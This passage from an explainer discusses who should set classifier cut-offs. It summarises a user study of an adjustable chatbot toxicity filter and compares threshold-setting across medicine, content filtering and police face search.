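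The dilemma applies to error tradeoffs only when one person's setting harms others, and even then a ban on choice may be unnecessary. The clinic can stop patients from crowding each other out by changing how it allocates places. On the road, someone's life may be at stake whichever way the car turns, and better allocation can't fix that, so the case for limiting users' settings is stronger.

### Choice within limits

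Chien and colleagues built a limit of this kind into a filter for a chatbot. They used two toxicity cut-offs, 0.35 and 0.70, on scores from Perspective. The chatbot showed replies scoring below 0.35 and blocked those scoring 0.70 or more. For replies in between, it named the phrase that had triggered the filter, gave the likely categories, such as insult or profanity, and asked whether the user wanted to see the reply. Users who looked could then allow that kind of content in future, block it, or put off the decision.

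The platform therefore controls the two ends of the scale and leaves the middle to the user. Users build up a list of phrases to allow or block rather than moving a cut-off, so someone can accept swearing and still reject slurs, which isn't possible with a single slider.

Thirty volunteers from Google DeepMind tried the system, and the analysis covered the 27 who passed an attention check. Each had two conversations about identity with a chatbot, one using the adjustable filter and one using a fixed cut-off of 0.35. When given the option to see a flagged reply, they always took it. They changed future filtering in 68% of cases, left it unchanged in 15% and postponed the decision in 17%. The adjustable filter intervened an average of 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 for the fixed one.

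The adjustable version scored 66.8 out of 100 for usability and the fixed one 58.9, an estimated difference of 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 13.8). But participants agreed less strongly that they could modify the chatbot's responses when using the adjustable version, by 0.81 points on a five-point scale (0.19 to 1.56). Chien and colleagues suggest that the questions may have led participants to expect more control than the system gave. Some participants were frustrated by things the filter didn't control, such as a chatbot that kept answering in Chinese.

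These results are encouraging but narrow. The volunteers came from groups interested in responsible AI at the company that ran the study, so curiosity may explain why they looked at every hidden reply. The researchers didn't ask about their backgrounds, so the study can't show whether the design helps the communities whose language these filters misjudge. Each question also interrupts the conversation, and Chien and colleagues acknowledge that correcting a system in real time is a burden.

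Chien and colleagues suggest that a platform could use the upper limit to block content that creates legal risk, but they also point out that the score measures how likely a reply is to be toxic, not how severe it is. A crude joke can score above 0.70 while a politely worded threat scores below it. A platform would need a separate classifier to block illegal content.

In medicine, the limits could come from professional guidance. A hospital using ADNEX might let patients choose any cut-off in the 5% to 40% range that clinicians found reasonable, and require a conversation before they choose one outside it. For a contagious disease, a health authority might set only an upper limit, since a patient who chooses a very low cut-off mostly inconveniences herself.

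Statins are among the easiest cases because they are widely available, according to an article from Stanford, and a patient can usually stop taking them. The table compares them with five other uses. The last column is a judgement based on the other four.

| Use | Who bears the errors? | Can they be undone? | How much do preferences differ? | Is there a shared limit? | Who should set the cut-off? |
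|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | Patient | Often, by stopping the drug, but not after a heart attack | Probably a lot | Rarely | Patient |
| Comment filter for one reader | Mainly the reader, slightly the speaker | Yes, by changing the filter | A lot | No | Reader |
| Surgery for a possible ovarian cancer | Patient | No | Reasonable cut-offs run from 5% to 40% | Sometimes, surgeons' time | Patient, with a doctor, within medical limits |
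| Screening with scarce follow-up | Patient and others in the queue | Sometimes, if a later test finds the disease | A lot | Yes | Patient, with places going to the highest risks first |
| Test for a contagious disease | Patient for false alarms, patient and contacts for misses | Not once others are infected | Unclear | Sometimes, in an outbreak | Patient, below a limit set by a health authority |
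| Police face search | Person wrongly matched, or victims and the public | Often not fully | Police and suspects want opposite things | Yes, officers' time to check matches | Legislature or independent body |
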